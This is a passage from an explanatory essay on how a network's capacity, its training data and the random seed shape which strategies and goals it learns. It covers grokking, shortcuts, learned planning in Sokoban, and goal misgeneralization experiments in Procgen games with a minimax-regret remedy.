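Wurgaft and colleagues also varied the width of the transformers' internal layers. Wider networks memorized more, and the fitted β fell exponentially as width increased. If the memorizing predictor takes 10,000 bits and the generalizing one 2,500, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 shrinks the complexity gap from about 35 to 12. With α at 0.5 and everything else unchanged, the switch to memorizing then comes almost nine times sooner.

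In these experiments, a tighter limit on width therefore kept the network using the simple strategy, which works on new tasks, although in other settings the simple strategy is an unreliable shortcut. It is unclear how far this result extends to larger networks. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) notes that larger networks often show a stronger simplicity bias. The two findings may be compatible, because the fitted β measures this bias only indirectly. Anything that makes memorizing easier for a wide network, including more room to store tasks, could lower β even if the network's general preference for simple functions were no weaker.

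### Grokking and efficient circuits

In *grokking*, a network first memorizes its training examples, getting them all right but failing on new ones. After much more training, it gets the new ones right as well. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) proposes an explanation that compares solutions by parameter norm. In the main task, a small transformer had to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. There are 12,769 possible questions, so the researchers could train it on some of them and test it on the rest.

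"Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency" describes a transformer trained on arithmetic as a mixture of two circuits, or internal mechanisms that produce answers. The memorizing circuit stores the training answers, and the generalizing circuit does the arithmetic. Both can get every training example right, but the training loss keeps falling as the network becomes more confident in the right answers. More confidence requires larger parameters, which weight decay penalizes. A circuit is *efficient* if it produces high confidence with a small parameter norm, and training gradually strengthens the more efficient circuit at the other's expense.

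Grokking happens when the generalizing circuit is more efficient than the memorizing circuit but slower to learn. Varma and colleagues checked this in a simulation with two artificial circuits. When both circuits learned equally fast, the network generalized straight away. When the generalizing circuit was less efficient, the network never generalized.

A memorizing circuit needs more parameter norm for each new example, while a generalizing circuit already handles new examples correctly. There should therefore be a *critical dataset size* at which the two are equally efficient. Suppose that, for a given level of confidence, the generalizing circuit needs a norm of 30 and the memorizing circuit needs 10 plus 1 for every 100 examples. The critical size is then 2,000 examples, and the network should end up generalizing if it has more data than that and memorizing if it has less.

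The theory also predicts that the strength of weight decay does not move the critical size. At a given level of confidence, the penalties on the two circuits are equal when

$$\frac{c}{2}P_{\text{mem}}(D)^2=\frac{c}{2}P_{\text{gen}}^2$$

where P is the norm each circuit needs and D is now the number of training examples. The strength c cancels, so doubling it makes both circuits more expensive without changing which is cheaper. It can still change how long the network takes to switch.

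Varma and colleagues tested this by taking networks that had learned to add perfectly and training them further on only part of the data. Below a certain amount of data, the networks went back to memorizing, and their accuracy on questions outside that data fell to nearly zero, which they call *ungrokking*. This happened at almost the same dataset size for every strength of weight decay they tried. They repeated the experiment on nine other tasks, with the same result on most.

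They also looked for *semi-grokking*, in which a network near the critical size learns a mixture of the two circuits. At least 6 of 200 runs showed it clearly, and one of them settled at 83 per cent accuracy on the test questions. In another run, accuracy stayed around 55 per cent for 10 million passes through the data and then rose to 100 per cent. An observer who stopped training during that plateau would have misjudged what the network would go on to learn.

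The critical size depended on more than the amount of data. Circuits' efficiency varied considerably with the random seed, so networks with the same training setup could learn different strategies near the critical size. The network's history also mattered. One network trained from scratch on about 2,000 examples reached roughly 70 per cent accuracy, while networks that had already grokked kept that level with only 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues therefore call the critical size "an oversimplified concept".

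The loss-complexity formula also doesn't fully explain grokking. If both solutions fit the training data equally well, their losses are equal, and the network should favor the simpler one from the start. But in grokking, the solution that appears first depends on how fast the network can learn each one, which neither Wurgaft's formula nor the main terms of Carroll's include.

### What later work found about grokking

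Later experiments support a connection between parameter norm and the timing of grokking. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) reports that, for a given design, task size and strength of weight decay, networks grok when their norm reaches nearly the same value. With strong weight decay, a tenfold change in the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, changed the time to grokking sevenfold but changed the norm at which networks grokked by less than 1 per cent. That value varied with weight decay, from about 49 to 63 across the strengths tested.

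The strength of weight decay also affects whether a network groks at all. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) trained networks with about 12,000 parameters to add numbers and take the remainder after dividing by 10. The share of runs that grokked was 20 per cent without weight decay, 27 per cent at a strength of 0.01, 90 per cent at 0.1 and 0 per cent at 1. This is consistent with Varma's prediction, which concerns where training ends up if it continues long enough and can still fit the data. But a developer with a fixed training budget could easily see networks learn different strategies at different strengths of weight decay.

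Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) pose a more serious challenge in *When Data Falls Short*. They trained new networks to imitate the output probabilities of a network that had already grokked a similar task. The new networks generalized from 20 per cent of the possible questions, too few for ordinary training to succeed. They generalized even without weight decay, and while their parameter norm was rising. This suggests that grokking does not require a falling norm. The result is weaker evidence against the critical size, because the older network's probabilities gave the new networks information that the answers alone did not contain.

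Varma and colleagues consider their explanation incomplete because grokking can happen without weight decay. They suggest that gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting parameters, may itself favour efficient circuits. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute unless someone can measure that effect separately.

The network's design also affects when grokking happens. In *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026) changed where a transformer places a standard component that rescales signals. The main variants grokked at very different speeds but ended up with similar solutions. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) tried to predict the onset of grokking by comparing the time networks need to memorize with the time they need to generalize. When weight decay was varied, this comparison added nothing to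 a prediction based on weight decay and task size alone. Efficiency probably helps explain grokking, but so far it is more useful for predicting which solution a network ends up with than when the network reaches it.

### From predictors to goals

All these forecasts depend on knowing the candidate solutions in advance. Wurgaft and colleagues consider two, and their formula applies only after an initial period in which the transformer resembles neither. More than one circuit can generalize, and *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) found that the choice of learning rule can influence which one a network develops. Varma and colleagues expect a realistic task such as modelling language to involve many circuits that differ in efficiency and in how fast they develop, so there may be no single transition to predict.

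Description length can also be a poor measure of what is simple for a transformer. In three of the classification conditions, the two predictors' programs had about the same compressed size, but the transformers behaved as if memorizing a few items was much simpler than copying a label. Wurgaft and colleagues had to multiply the generalizing predictor's code size by five to get good forecasts. They chose this factor after seeing the transformers' behaviour, which someone making a forecast before training could not do.

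The close match between forecasts and outputs was also shown only on familiar tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues gave the transformers new tasks too, and performance on them got worse after the switch to memorizing, but they did not test the formula's detailed forecasts there. Goal misgeneralization is about which goal a system pursues in such new conditions. Switching between the two predictors changes a transformer's strategy, but nothing in the experiments suggests that it changes the goal. Both predictors predict the next item and differ only in what they assume about its source.

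To apply the formula to the cleaning robot, we would treat a full bag and clean floors as the two candidate goals. If aiming for clean floors scored slightly better in training but was more complicated, the formula would predict that the robot aims to fill its bag at first and switches to cleaning floors after enough training. To predict when it would switch, its maker would need to know how complicated each goal is for that particular network. If both goals scored equally well in the training rooms, the loss gap would be zero, and more training would never produce the switch.

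## Small budgets, shortcuts and heuristics

A bigger network might switch the cleaning robot from filling its bag to cleaning floors, even if more training would not. A small network has less room for a complicated solution, so it might be expected to learn a simple rule that usually works. Researchers have tested this idea mostly on *shortcuts*, which are rules based on a feature that predicts the right answer in training but not in general. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) gives the example of a network that recognises boats partly by their background. The background is a *spurious feature*, and the boat itself is the *core feature*. Using the background can improve accuracy on images like those in training, so training may reinforce it.

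A shortcut in a classifier is roughly like a proxy goal in an agent, and it is easier to study because a researcher can show the network a boat on a lawn and check whether it still labels it a boat. In some experiments, small budgets produce rules that need little computation, but in others the largest networks rely on shortcuts the most.

### Heuristics from a short description

*Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference* (Binz, Gershman and colleagues, 2022) trained networks to predict which of two options was better from four numerical features. Each task had ten choices, with feedback after each, and the feature weights changed between tasks. An ideal decision-maker would estimate all four weights and add up the weighted differences between the options. The researchers also penalized the networks' description length during training.

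Which heuristic the penalized network learned depended on what stayed the same from task to task. When the features always came in order of importance, it based its choices almost entirely on the first one. When a higher value always counted in an option's favour, it gave every feature the same weight and compared the totals. Psychologists had already proposed both heuristics to explain human choices. The two can lead to different choices. If option A leads option B by 3 on the most important feature and trails by 2 on each of the others, a network using the first heuristic chooses A and one using the second chooses B.

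Consistent use of the heuristics required both the penalty and a suitable environment. Without the penalty, networks leaned towards the heuristics at first but based many later choices on weighted combinations of features. When the features came in no particular order and could count for or against an option, even penalized networks used neither heuristic. A forecaster would therefore need to know both the limit and the training tasks.

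People given the same information made similar choices. Binz and colleagues asked students to predict the winners of sports contests between aliens. When the features came in order of importance, a single-feature rule best described 23 of 28 participants. When higher values were always better, equal weighting best described all 24. In the first experiment, people whose choices fitted a heavier penalty also tended to answer faster.

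These heuristics were ways of finding the right answer, not substitutes for it. But if someone shuffled the features after training, a network that relied on the first feature would probably keep doing so, and its heuristic would become a shortcut.

### What compressed networks lose

Developers often shrink networks so they run on cheaper hardware. *Pruning* sets some parameters, usually the smallest, to zero, and *quantization* stores each number less precisely. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) pruned image classifiers during training and compared 30 networks at each level of pruning. Removing half the parameters lowered average accuracy from 76.7 to 75.9 per cent, and removing 90 per cent lowered it to 72.6.

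With 90 per cent of the parameters removed, accuracy on 637 of the 1,000 image classes changed by significantly more or less than the average. A few classes lost a lot of accuracy, while the gains were smaller. The pruned and unpruned networks disagreed about the most likely label for around 10 per cent of the test images. These images were difficult even for an unpruned network, which got only about 40 per cent of them right.

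Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to describe a sample of images. About 44 per cent of the images affected by pruning called for a fine distinction, such as rock crab or fiddler crab, compared with 9 per cent of the others. The researchers concluded that pruning mainly damages performance on unusual cases. This is consistent with a smaller budget favouring rules for common cases, but a model can lose rare cases without adopting a shortcut. Some of the lost accuracy may not be a real loss, because people judged the official label wrong or inadequate for 20 per cent of the affected images.

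*Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (2025) measured shortcuts more directly, in quantized models that handle both images and text. Standard quantization methods increased a measure of reliance on spurious features by 2.7 per cent when parameters were stored in 8 bits and by 12.5 per cent at 4 bits. A method that rotates the model's internal signals before rounding them caused no significant increase at 8 bits and a 3.7 per cent increase at 4 bits. The effect of lower precision on shortcuts can therefore depend on the quantization method.

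Other findings also count against a simple link between compression and shortcuts. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) describes work by Borobia and colleagues, who found that when language models are pruned, rarely active internal features survive better than frequently active ones. These features may no longer affect the output, however. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports that adjusting the parameters in larger steps during training makes networks easier to compress and less dependent on spurious features.

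### Why a larger network may prefer the shortcut

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, found that extra capacity can make networks rely more on shortcuts. They trained networks of different widths to tell whether people in photographs had blond hair. Few of the blond people were men, so the networks could use gender as a shortcut. To discourage this, the researchers gave rare groups, such as blond men, extra weight in training. The narrowest network misclassified 25.6 per cent of the photographs in its worst group. Networks wide enough to fit every training photograph misclassified more than 60 per cent in their worst group, even though their average accuracy was better.

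Suppose a network must tell boats from cars. In 900 of its 1,000 training photographs, the boats are on water and the cars are on roads. The other 100 are exceptions, such as boats on trailers and cars on ferries. The background is always clear, so a rule based on it gets only the 100 exceptions wrong. A rule based on the vehicle's shape gets 150 photographs wrong, because the shape is misleading in 15 per cent of them.

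A large network can reach zero training error with either rule by memorizing the photographs the rule gets wrong. Sagawa and colleagues argue that training then favours the rule that leaves less to memorize. Here that is the background rule, which leaves 100 photographs instead of 150. Memorizing those 100 does not help with new photographs, so the network will mislabel most new boats on trailers.

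A small network cannot memorize the exceptions, so it has to use the rule with the lower training error. If each exception counts nine times, the exceptions together count as much as the other 900 photographs. The background rule then has an error of 50 per cent and the shape rule 15 per cent, so the small network uses shape. The extra weight makes no difference to the large network, which ends up with no training errors to weight.

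| Training photographs | Error using background | Error using shape | Small network uses | Large network uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000, equal weight | 10% | 15% | Background | Background |
| All 1,000, exceptions count nine times | 50% | 15% | Shape | Background |
| 100 usual, 100 exceptions | 50% | 15% | Shape | Shape |

The first row matches another of their findings, that networks of every size did badly on their worst group when rare groups were given no extra weight. The last row corresponds to a remedy they tested, which was to discard photographs from the common groups until all the groups were the same size. This left 3.4 per cent of the hair-colour data, and a large network trained on it had a worst-group error of only 15.1 per cent.

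Sagawa and colleagues also proved a version of this result for a simple linear model. As in the explanation of grokking, memorizing more examples takes a larger parameter norm, and training is biased toward smaller norms. When exceptions are rare enough and the spurious feature is reliable enough, a large model gets at least two thirds of the examples wrong in the group it does worst on, while a small model can get less than a quarter wrong. In simulations with groups of equal size, larger models did better on the worst group too.

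So a limit on size can favour the intended rule, but in these experiments it did so only when the designer had already identified the exceptions and given them more weight, which requires suspecting the shortcut.

### Size and depth in newer models

Among much larger models, size seems to have only a modest effect on shortcut learning. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) compared language models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all trained on the same example answers. The examples contained accidental patterns. For instance, the models learned to leave out a friendly introduction when a request contained the phrase "Write a Python function". All three models learned such patterns, the smallest most consistently, but there was no clear trend with size.

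*The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) tested three reward models (models that score other models' answers) with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The larger ones were more accurate overall, but all three did poorly on some unfamiliar data. A training method designed to discourage shortcuts raised average accuracy on unfamiliar data by 6.4 points for the smallest model, 6.8 for the middle one and 10.4 for the largest. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) used 124 spurious patterns to test 15 models that answer questions about images. Even the best models of the time often relied on these patterns.

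These results do not contradict Sagawa's, because even a 2-billion-parameter model is far larger than the narrow networks that did well in Sagawa's experiments. But these results suggest that a forecaster would learn more from the training data than from the parameter count.

It also matters which resource is scarce. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (Butkus, Garzón Gupta and Kriegeskorte, 2026) trained over a thousand image classifiers with separate penalties on width, number of layers and number of processing steps. Networks heavily penalised for layers drew on evidence scattered across the image, while less restricted ones focused on parts of the object, such as a dog's face. This may be a move towards shortcuts, but the restricted networks were also less accurate, and among networks of equal accuracy the difference was only a small trend. Penalising width had a similar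 effect, and a network could often make up for a shortage of one resource by using more of another.

### Arithmetic by many partial rules

Researchers cannot tell from accuracy alone whether a network uses one general method or many heuristics, so some study its internal computations. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models answer questions such as 226 − 68 without writing out any working. In a model with 8 billion parameters, they found that about 200 neurons (single units in the network) in each of the later layers, or about 1.5 per cent of the layer, were enough to produce the right answers.

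The researchers matched 91 per cent of these neurons to simple rules. One neuron became active when the answer to a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and made numbers in that range more likely. Others responded to patterns in the numbers being added or subtracted, such as whether the first was even. As a simplified case, suppose one rule favours answers from 150 to 180, another favours numbers ending in 8, and a third favours numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158 satisfies all three, so the rules together give an answer that none of them gives alone.

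To check that the rules mattered, Nikankin and colleagues switched off the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy fell from about 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where the rule applied, and by less on other problems. They also tracked one model through training and found that the rules accumulated gradually instead of replacing some earlier method.

A list of the rules would not be enough to predict the model's mistakes. The problems the model got wrong had slightly more relevant neurons than the ones it got right, but in total these neurons gave the correct answer less support. A forecaster would need to know both which rule each neuron follows and how strongly it responds.

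Small budgets alone do not explain this collection of rules. The small transformers that grokked addition with remainders learned a general method, while Nikankin's largest model, with 70 billion parameters, still used many partial rules. But the language models had learned arithmetic alongside everything else in their training data, and they had to answer immediately. They also processed numbers such as 226 as single units, which makes it harder to use the digit-by-digit method that children learn.

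Language models can perform much better when they have time to write out their working. Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, gave 25 language models a puzzle that required tracking swapped boxes. Without written steps, no model with up to 14 billion parameters did better than chance once there were four or more swaps. When Xin replaced one step in a model's working with a wrong one, larger models were more likely to carry the change through to their answer, which suggests that they were following the written procedure.

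### A network that learned to plan

Some networks learn to plan without having a planner built in. The best-studied example plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The network runs the same three layers three times before each move and carries its memory over to the next move. Training rewards it for good play without giving it a model of the game.

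In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained simple formulas to read a box-pushing network's internal activity and predict where it would push each box. They could see complete routes form before the boxes moved. In one level, the network started with an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. Changing the internal plan also changed the network's moves. During training, the plans appeared at about the same time as the network's ability to benefit from extra computation.

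Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, let the network process the opening position for six extra steps before it could move, and its success rate rose by 4.7 per cent. In the levels that it solved only with these extra steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have them. The network also often walked in a circle before touching a box, although every step reduced its reward. Its plan improved faster during these circles than at other times, and the six extra steps eliminated about three quarters of the circles that occurred early in a level.

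Too little thinking time could therefore mislead an observer about the network's goal. Training gave 1 point for each box placed on a target and 10 for completing the level. If the network pushes the first box into place immediately and blocks the rest, its goal seems to be only to place the next box. With six more thinking steps, the same network, with unchanged parameters, may wait and complete the level. An unfinished plan explains the early push better than a different goal does.

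In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of how the network builds its plans. It extends routes one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a route meets an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases its last few steps, which leaves room for another route. The connections that continue a route in a straight line are stronger than those that turn it, so routes tend to turn only when they cannot go straight.

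The planner is made of local rules that combine into a plan for the whole board. The earlier Sokoban study tentatively concluded that the network does not search in the usual sense of comparing several complete plans and picking the best. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kind of mechanism in four networks trained with other random seeds. This is some evidence that the way the networks plan is consistent across training runs, but it does not establish which goals they would pursue in new conditions.

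This network has only 1.29 million parameters, so learned planning does not require a huge model. A network can still be too small for its task. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained agents to find food and water while avoiding predators. Agents with 512 memory units explored first and later returned directly to places where they had found food. Agents with 64 units did much worse, but pruning 90 per cent of the larger network's connections during training only slightly reduced its performance.

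### One cheap goal or many local rules

Limits on computation can lead a system to learn a single simple goal or a collection of rules that each apply in certain situations. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* predicts that pressure for a short description leads to a single goal and pressure for speed leads to a collection of rules. The evidence fits this loosely. Binz's networks had to have short descriptions, and they used one heuristic throughout an environment. Nikankin's language models had billions of parameters but had to answer immediately, and they used many rules. The Sokoban network had few parameters but could reuse them over many steps, and it learned to plan. These systems differ in too many other ways for the comparison to be conclusive. A better test would vary storage and running time separately on the same task.

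A system with a single goal is easier to predict, even if the goal is wrong. If we know that a cleaning robot's goal is to fill its bag, we can predict trouble with potted plants, sandpits and fireplace ashes. Seeing it vacuum up the soil from a potted plant is also evidence about what it will do with the ashes.

A limit can be more useful for prediction if we already know the goal. In *Memory Allocation in Resource-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Tamborski and Abel (2025) gave a planner a fixed amount of memory and a choice of four destinations, with larger rewards further away. The planner could reliably earn a reward only when its plan had room for all the steps to a destination. An observer who knew the rewards and the available memory could therefore rule out destinations that were too far away, but Tamborski and Abel had chosen the planner's goal themselves.

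Now suppose the cleaning robot has only local rules. It makes a second pass over dark patches, steers around upright objects, and follows the wall when its motor runs quietly. Near the plant, the rule about dark patches draws it towards spilled soil, while the rule about upright objects steers it away from the pot. Its behaviour there depends on which rule is stronger, and we can infer little from that about what it will do at the fireplace. "Clean the floor" might describe its behaviour very well in the training rooms, but there might be no single goal that describes it in a new home, and then there would be no behavioural objective to forecast.

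A robot that gets stuck when its rules conflict may be less prone to goal misgeneralization, because getting stuck is only a failure of capability. It would still be hard to predict where the robot would get stuck.

The difference between a goal and a collection of rules is partly a matter of degree. Nikankin's models use hundreds of partial rules, but on the sums they usually get right, "gives the correct answer" predicts their output better than any short list of those rules. An observer has to test cases where the rules give conflicting answers or stop working to find out whether that description holds more widely.

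## Which goal is learned when several fit the training data

Even if an agent has a single goal, a forecaster has to work out which one, because several goals may lead to the same behaviour and score in training. Langosco and colleagues ran the first systematic experiments on this. They trained agents on games in which the same actions achieved two goals, then changed the games so that the two goals required different actions.

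### Four games with two possible goals

The games came from Procgen, a set of arcade-style games with randomly generated levels. The agents received only the screen's pixels as input and trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels.

| Game | In training | In the test | What the agent pursued |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | A coin lies at the right-hand end of the level | The coin can lie anywhere | The right-hand end |
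| Cheese maze | The cheese is in the upper right corner | The cheese can be anywhere | The upper right corner |
| Line maze | A yellow line is the goal | There is a yellow gem and a red line | Usually the gem |
| Keys and chests | There are twice as many chests as keys | There are twice as many keys as chests | Keys |

In CoinRun, the agent scored only by reaching the coin, which was worth 10 points. In the test, the agent still avoided enemies and obstacles but generally ran past the coin. It missed the coin less often than an agent that could not see the coin would have, so it did not ignore the coin entirely. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, agents went for the coin far more often in the test.

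The preference for the corner in the cheese maze was harder to remove. The researchers let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner, and agents kept heading for the corner until that region was quite large. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated this experiment and tried a remedy. They had the language model GPT-4 compare pairs of an agent's routes, trained a scoring rule on those comparisons, and used the rule as the reward for the last third of training. This improved test scores for seven of the region sizes. It did not help when the cheese was always in the corner during training, probably because heading for the cheese then always meant heading for the corner.

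In the line maze, the agent had to choose between a yellow gem, which matched its old goal in colour, and a red line, which matched it in shape. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, excluding those in which it had to cross the line to reach the gem.

In the keys and chests game, the agent earned a reward only for opening a chest, which used up a key. When there were many keys, it collected all of them before opening the last chest, although it could use only half. Occasionally it spent the rest of a level trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

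Langosco and colleagues also tested whether their "agent" and "device" accounts could distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence. They wrote rules to generate paths through a 20-by-20 grid, then calculated the probability of the agent account for each kind of path. It was over 99.9 per cent for paths that led efficiently to the goal's old position, and about 7 per cent for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorized route. The calculation is impractical for large environments, so the goals in the table are the researchers' interpretations of what the agents did.

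### One agent, two proxies

The CoinRun agent had an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which estimated how much reward was still to come. Training used the critic's estimates to improve the actor. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images with and without a coin. The coin made no detectable difference, but the estimates were much higher at the end of the level.

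In training, the coin was always next to a wall, so the agent might have learned to go to the wall or simply to move right. To find out which, the researchers made a wall that the agent could walk through. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor went through it and continued right in all 114 trials. A single training run had produced different proxies in the critic and the actor. Anyone who had inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have expected it to stop at the wall.

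### Were the proxies easier to learn?

Langosco and colleagues give two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization. Training must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that work in new levels, since otherwise it tends to memorize sequences of moves. There must also be a proxy goal it could learn. Most realistic tasks meet both conditions, so the conditions don't help much in predicting which goal an agent will learn. The researchers suggest that agents will tend to learn proxies that are easier to learn than the intended objective. A proxy may use simpler features, or features that the network is biased towards for other reasons, or it may bring success more often.

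The keys and chests result fits the idea that agents learn the goal they achieve more often, because the agent needs a key before it can open a chest. Frequency explains less in CoinRun and the cheese maze, where the agent reaches the end or the corner only once per level, the same as for the coin or the cheese. Learning to go in a fixed direction or to a fixed location may be simpler for a network than learning to recognise an object. The cheese maze is the best evidence for this, because agents still preferred the corner when going there did not always earn the reward in training.

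In the line maze, the network can read colour from a single pixel but has to work out shape from several. That might make colour simpler, but the researchers did not measure how simple any of these goals were. If the agent had chosen the red line, someone could have argued that a line is simpler than a gem. The results are consistent with a preference for simple goals, but they do not show that anyone could have predicted the goals from their simplicity.

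### The same training with a different seed

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a more specific explanation for the preference for colour. The game shrank each image before the agent saw it, which made the line disappear about half the time and the gem about 20 per cent of the time, so the agent often had no red line to choose. Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler maze in which both objects were always visible, trained over 1,000 agents and tested them on over 10 million episodes.

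The researchers first trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed. Most strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment, though several had no preference. But when they replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents went for the line, while others still went for the gem.

The agents received each image as three grids of numbers, called channels, for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent could detect the yellow line through either channel. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that agents relying on the green channel preferred the green line, while those relying on the red channel preferred the yellow gem. The textured backgrounds contained unequal amounts of red, green and blue, which may explain why the red line had not divided the agents in the same way.

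They then trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds. When these agents had to choose between a red line and a green line, they split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. The agents' preferences for the green line over the red one accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in their preferences for the yellow gem over the red line. The apparent preference for colour over shape therefore depended largely on which colour channel an agent had learned to use, which in turn depended on the random seed.

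This explanation is incomplete. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, which was visible only in the red channel. These agents should all have learned to use that channel, but about half preferred a yellow line and half preferred a red gem. The researchers could not explain why. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, there was also one exception that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still moving competently.

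Differences like these arise from *underspecification*, where several solutions do equally well in training but behave differently elsewhere. The network's biases and chance then determine which one it learns. Ramanauskas and Şimşek cite earlier work by D'Amour and colleagues, who found that changing the seed had similar effects in several other areas of machine learning.

Langosco and colleagues reported consistent behaviour across several seeds. The two findings are compatible, partly because an uncommon outcome can easily be absent from a few runs. If 5 per cent of runs produce a different goal, there is a 77 per cent chance that five runs will all agree. The choice of test also matters, because the same 100 agents behaved much more alike when the line was red than when it was green. Ramanauskas and Şimşek re-examined only the line maze, so their results do not cast doubt on the agents'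 consistency in CoinRun or the cheese maze.

### When shape matters more than colour

In other mazes, agents trained to reach a single object tended to pursue objects of the same shape more than objects of the same colour. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 298 agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a black ring. Some agents trained on one object, and others on one and then another. The researchers tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects. The cross shape had the strongest influence on which objects agents pursued, and the colour black had the weakest.

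The agents' preferences were fairly orderly, even for pairs of objects they had never seen together. Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to give each object a score for each agent. In about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often.

The order of training mattered too. Features of the first object remained attractive after the agent trained on a second. If the two objects shared a feature, that feature became more attractive, and the agent learned to value the second object's new feature less. An agent that trained on a red cross and then a black cross would therefore tend to value crosses strongly and black only a little.

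Brown and Young used these patterns to predict preferences from the training recipe. Their model gives each feature a salience, s, which reflects how strongly training on that feature makes it attractive. In a simplified version, where the agent starts with no preferences and does not confuse features, training on goal g gives another object x the value

$$V(x)=V(g)\,\frac{\sum_{f\in x\cap g}s_f^2}{\sum_{f\in g}s_f^2}$$

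The top sum covers the features the two objects share, and the bottom sum covers all the goal's features. Suppose shape has a salience of 2 and colour a salience of 1. If training gives a red cross a value of 5, a blue cross will have a value of 4 and a red ring a value of 1. Under the model, the agent then has a 1/(1 + e⁻³), or 95 per cent, chance of choosing the blue cross over the red ring.

The full model has 57 fitted numbers, all shared across agents. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it predicted the preferences of agents with two stages better than the alternatives they tried. A version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so order seems to have had a fairly small effect overall.

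This is evidence that goals can be predicted, but the researchers had to estimate the saliences from the behaviour of similar agents. They also trained only one agent per recipe, so they did not measure how much the preferences vary with the random seed. A forecaster cannot assume that either colour or shape is always easier to learn, and would have to measure salience for the particular kind of network and images.

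### When exceptions are rare

Training may include a few situations where the proxy and the intended objective lead to different behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls these distinguishing levels. Suppose they make up a share α of the training levels, and each level has a score between 0 and 1. An agent that always pursues the proxy loses nothing in the other levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average score is at most α below the best possible.

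Training rarely reaches the best possible score. If it can stop anywhere within ε of that score, and the share of distinguishing levels, α, is no larger than ε, it may produce an agent that pursues the proxy. For example, if 1 per cent of levels are distinguishing and training stops within 2 percentage points of the best score, an agent that pursues the proxy could reach that score. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that such an agent exists under these conditions, but whether training produces it depends on the network's biases.

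Their proposed solution is to train for *minimax regret*. An agent's regret in a level is the difference between the best possible score there and the agent's own score. Instead of maximizing the average score, training minimizes the largest regret that an adversary can find:

$$\min_\pi\max_\theta\big[V^*(\theta)-V(\pi,\theta)\big]$$

Here V(π,θ) is the score of policy π in level θ, and V* is the best possible score. A policy that plays every level perfectly has zero regret, so the lowest possible maximum regret is zero. Any policy within ε of that minimum has regret of at most ε in every level, however rare. Pursuing a proxy therefore cannot make it do badly in new conditions that the adversary could have chosen.

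The guarantee is weaker if no available policy can play every level perfectly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a more general version for this case. They mainly have in mind agents that cannot see everything they need, but the same proof should cover a network that is too small to play every level perfectly. If the network cannot get its largest regret below 0.3, training for minimax regret does not push it to reduce a regret of 0.2 in other levels, even if it could play those levels perfectly. It could therefore pursue a proxy in those levels.

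The researchers tested the idea in three grid worlds: a maze with cheese usually in the corner, one with cheese usually on a dish, and a version of keys and chests. They varied the share of levels that distinguished the goal from the proxy from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. In the corner and keys games, agents given ordinary training on randomly sampled levels pursued the proxy until about 1 in 10 levels were distinguishing. In the dish game, 1 in 100 was enough to prevent this.

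The regret-based methods repeatedly trained the agent on levels where its estimated regret was high. In the corner game, all of them prevented misgeneralization when 1 per cent of levels were distinguishing. The most successful method also edited those levels to make similar ones and used the exact best possible score for each level to calculate regret. It worked well in all three games, even when only 1 level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

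Developers of more complicated systems will rarely know the best possible score. When the same method used the best score achieved so far as an estimate, it did worse than ordinary training on the keys-and-chests task. Agents rarely scored highly by chance in levels with few chests, so the estimates for those levels were too low, and so was the measured regret.

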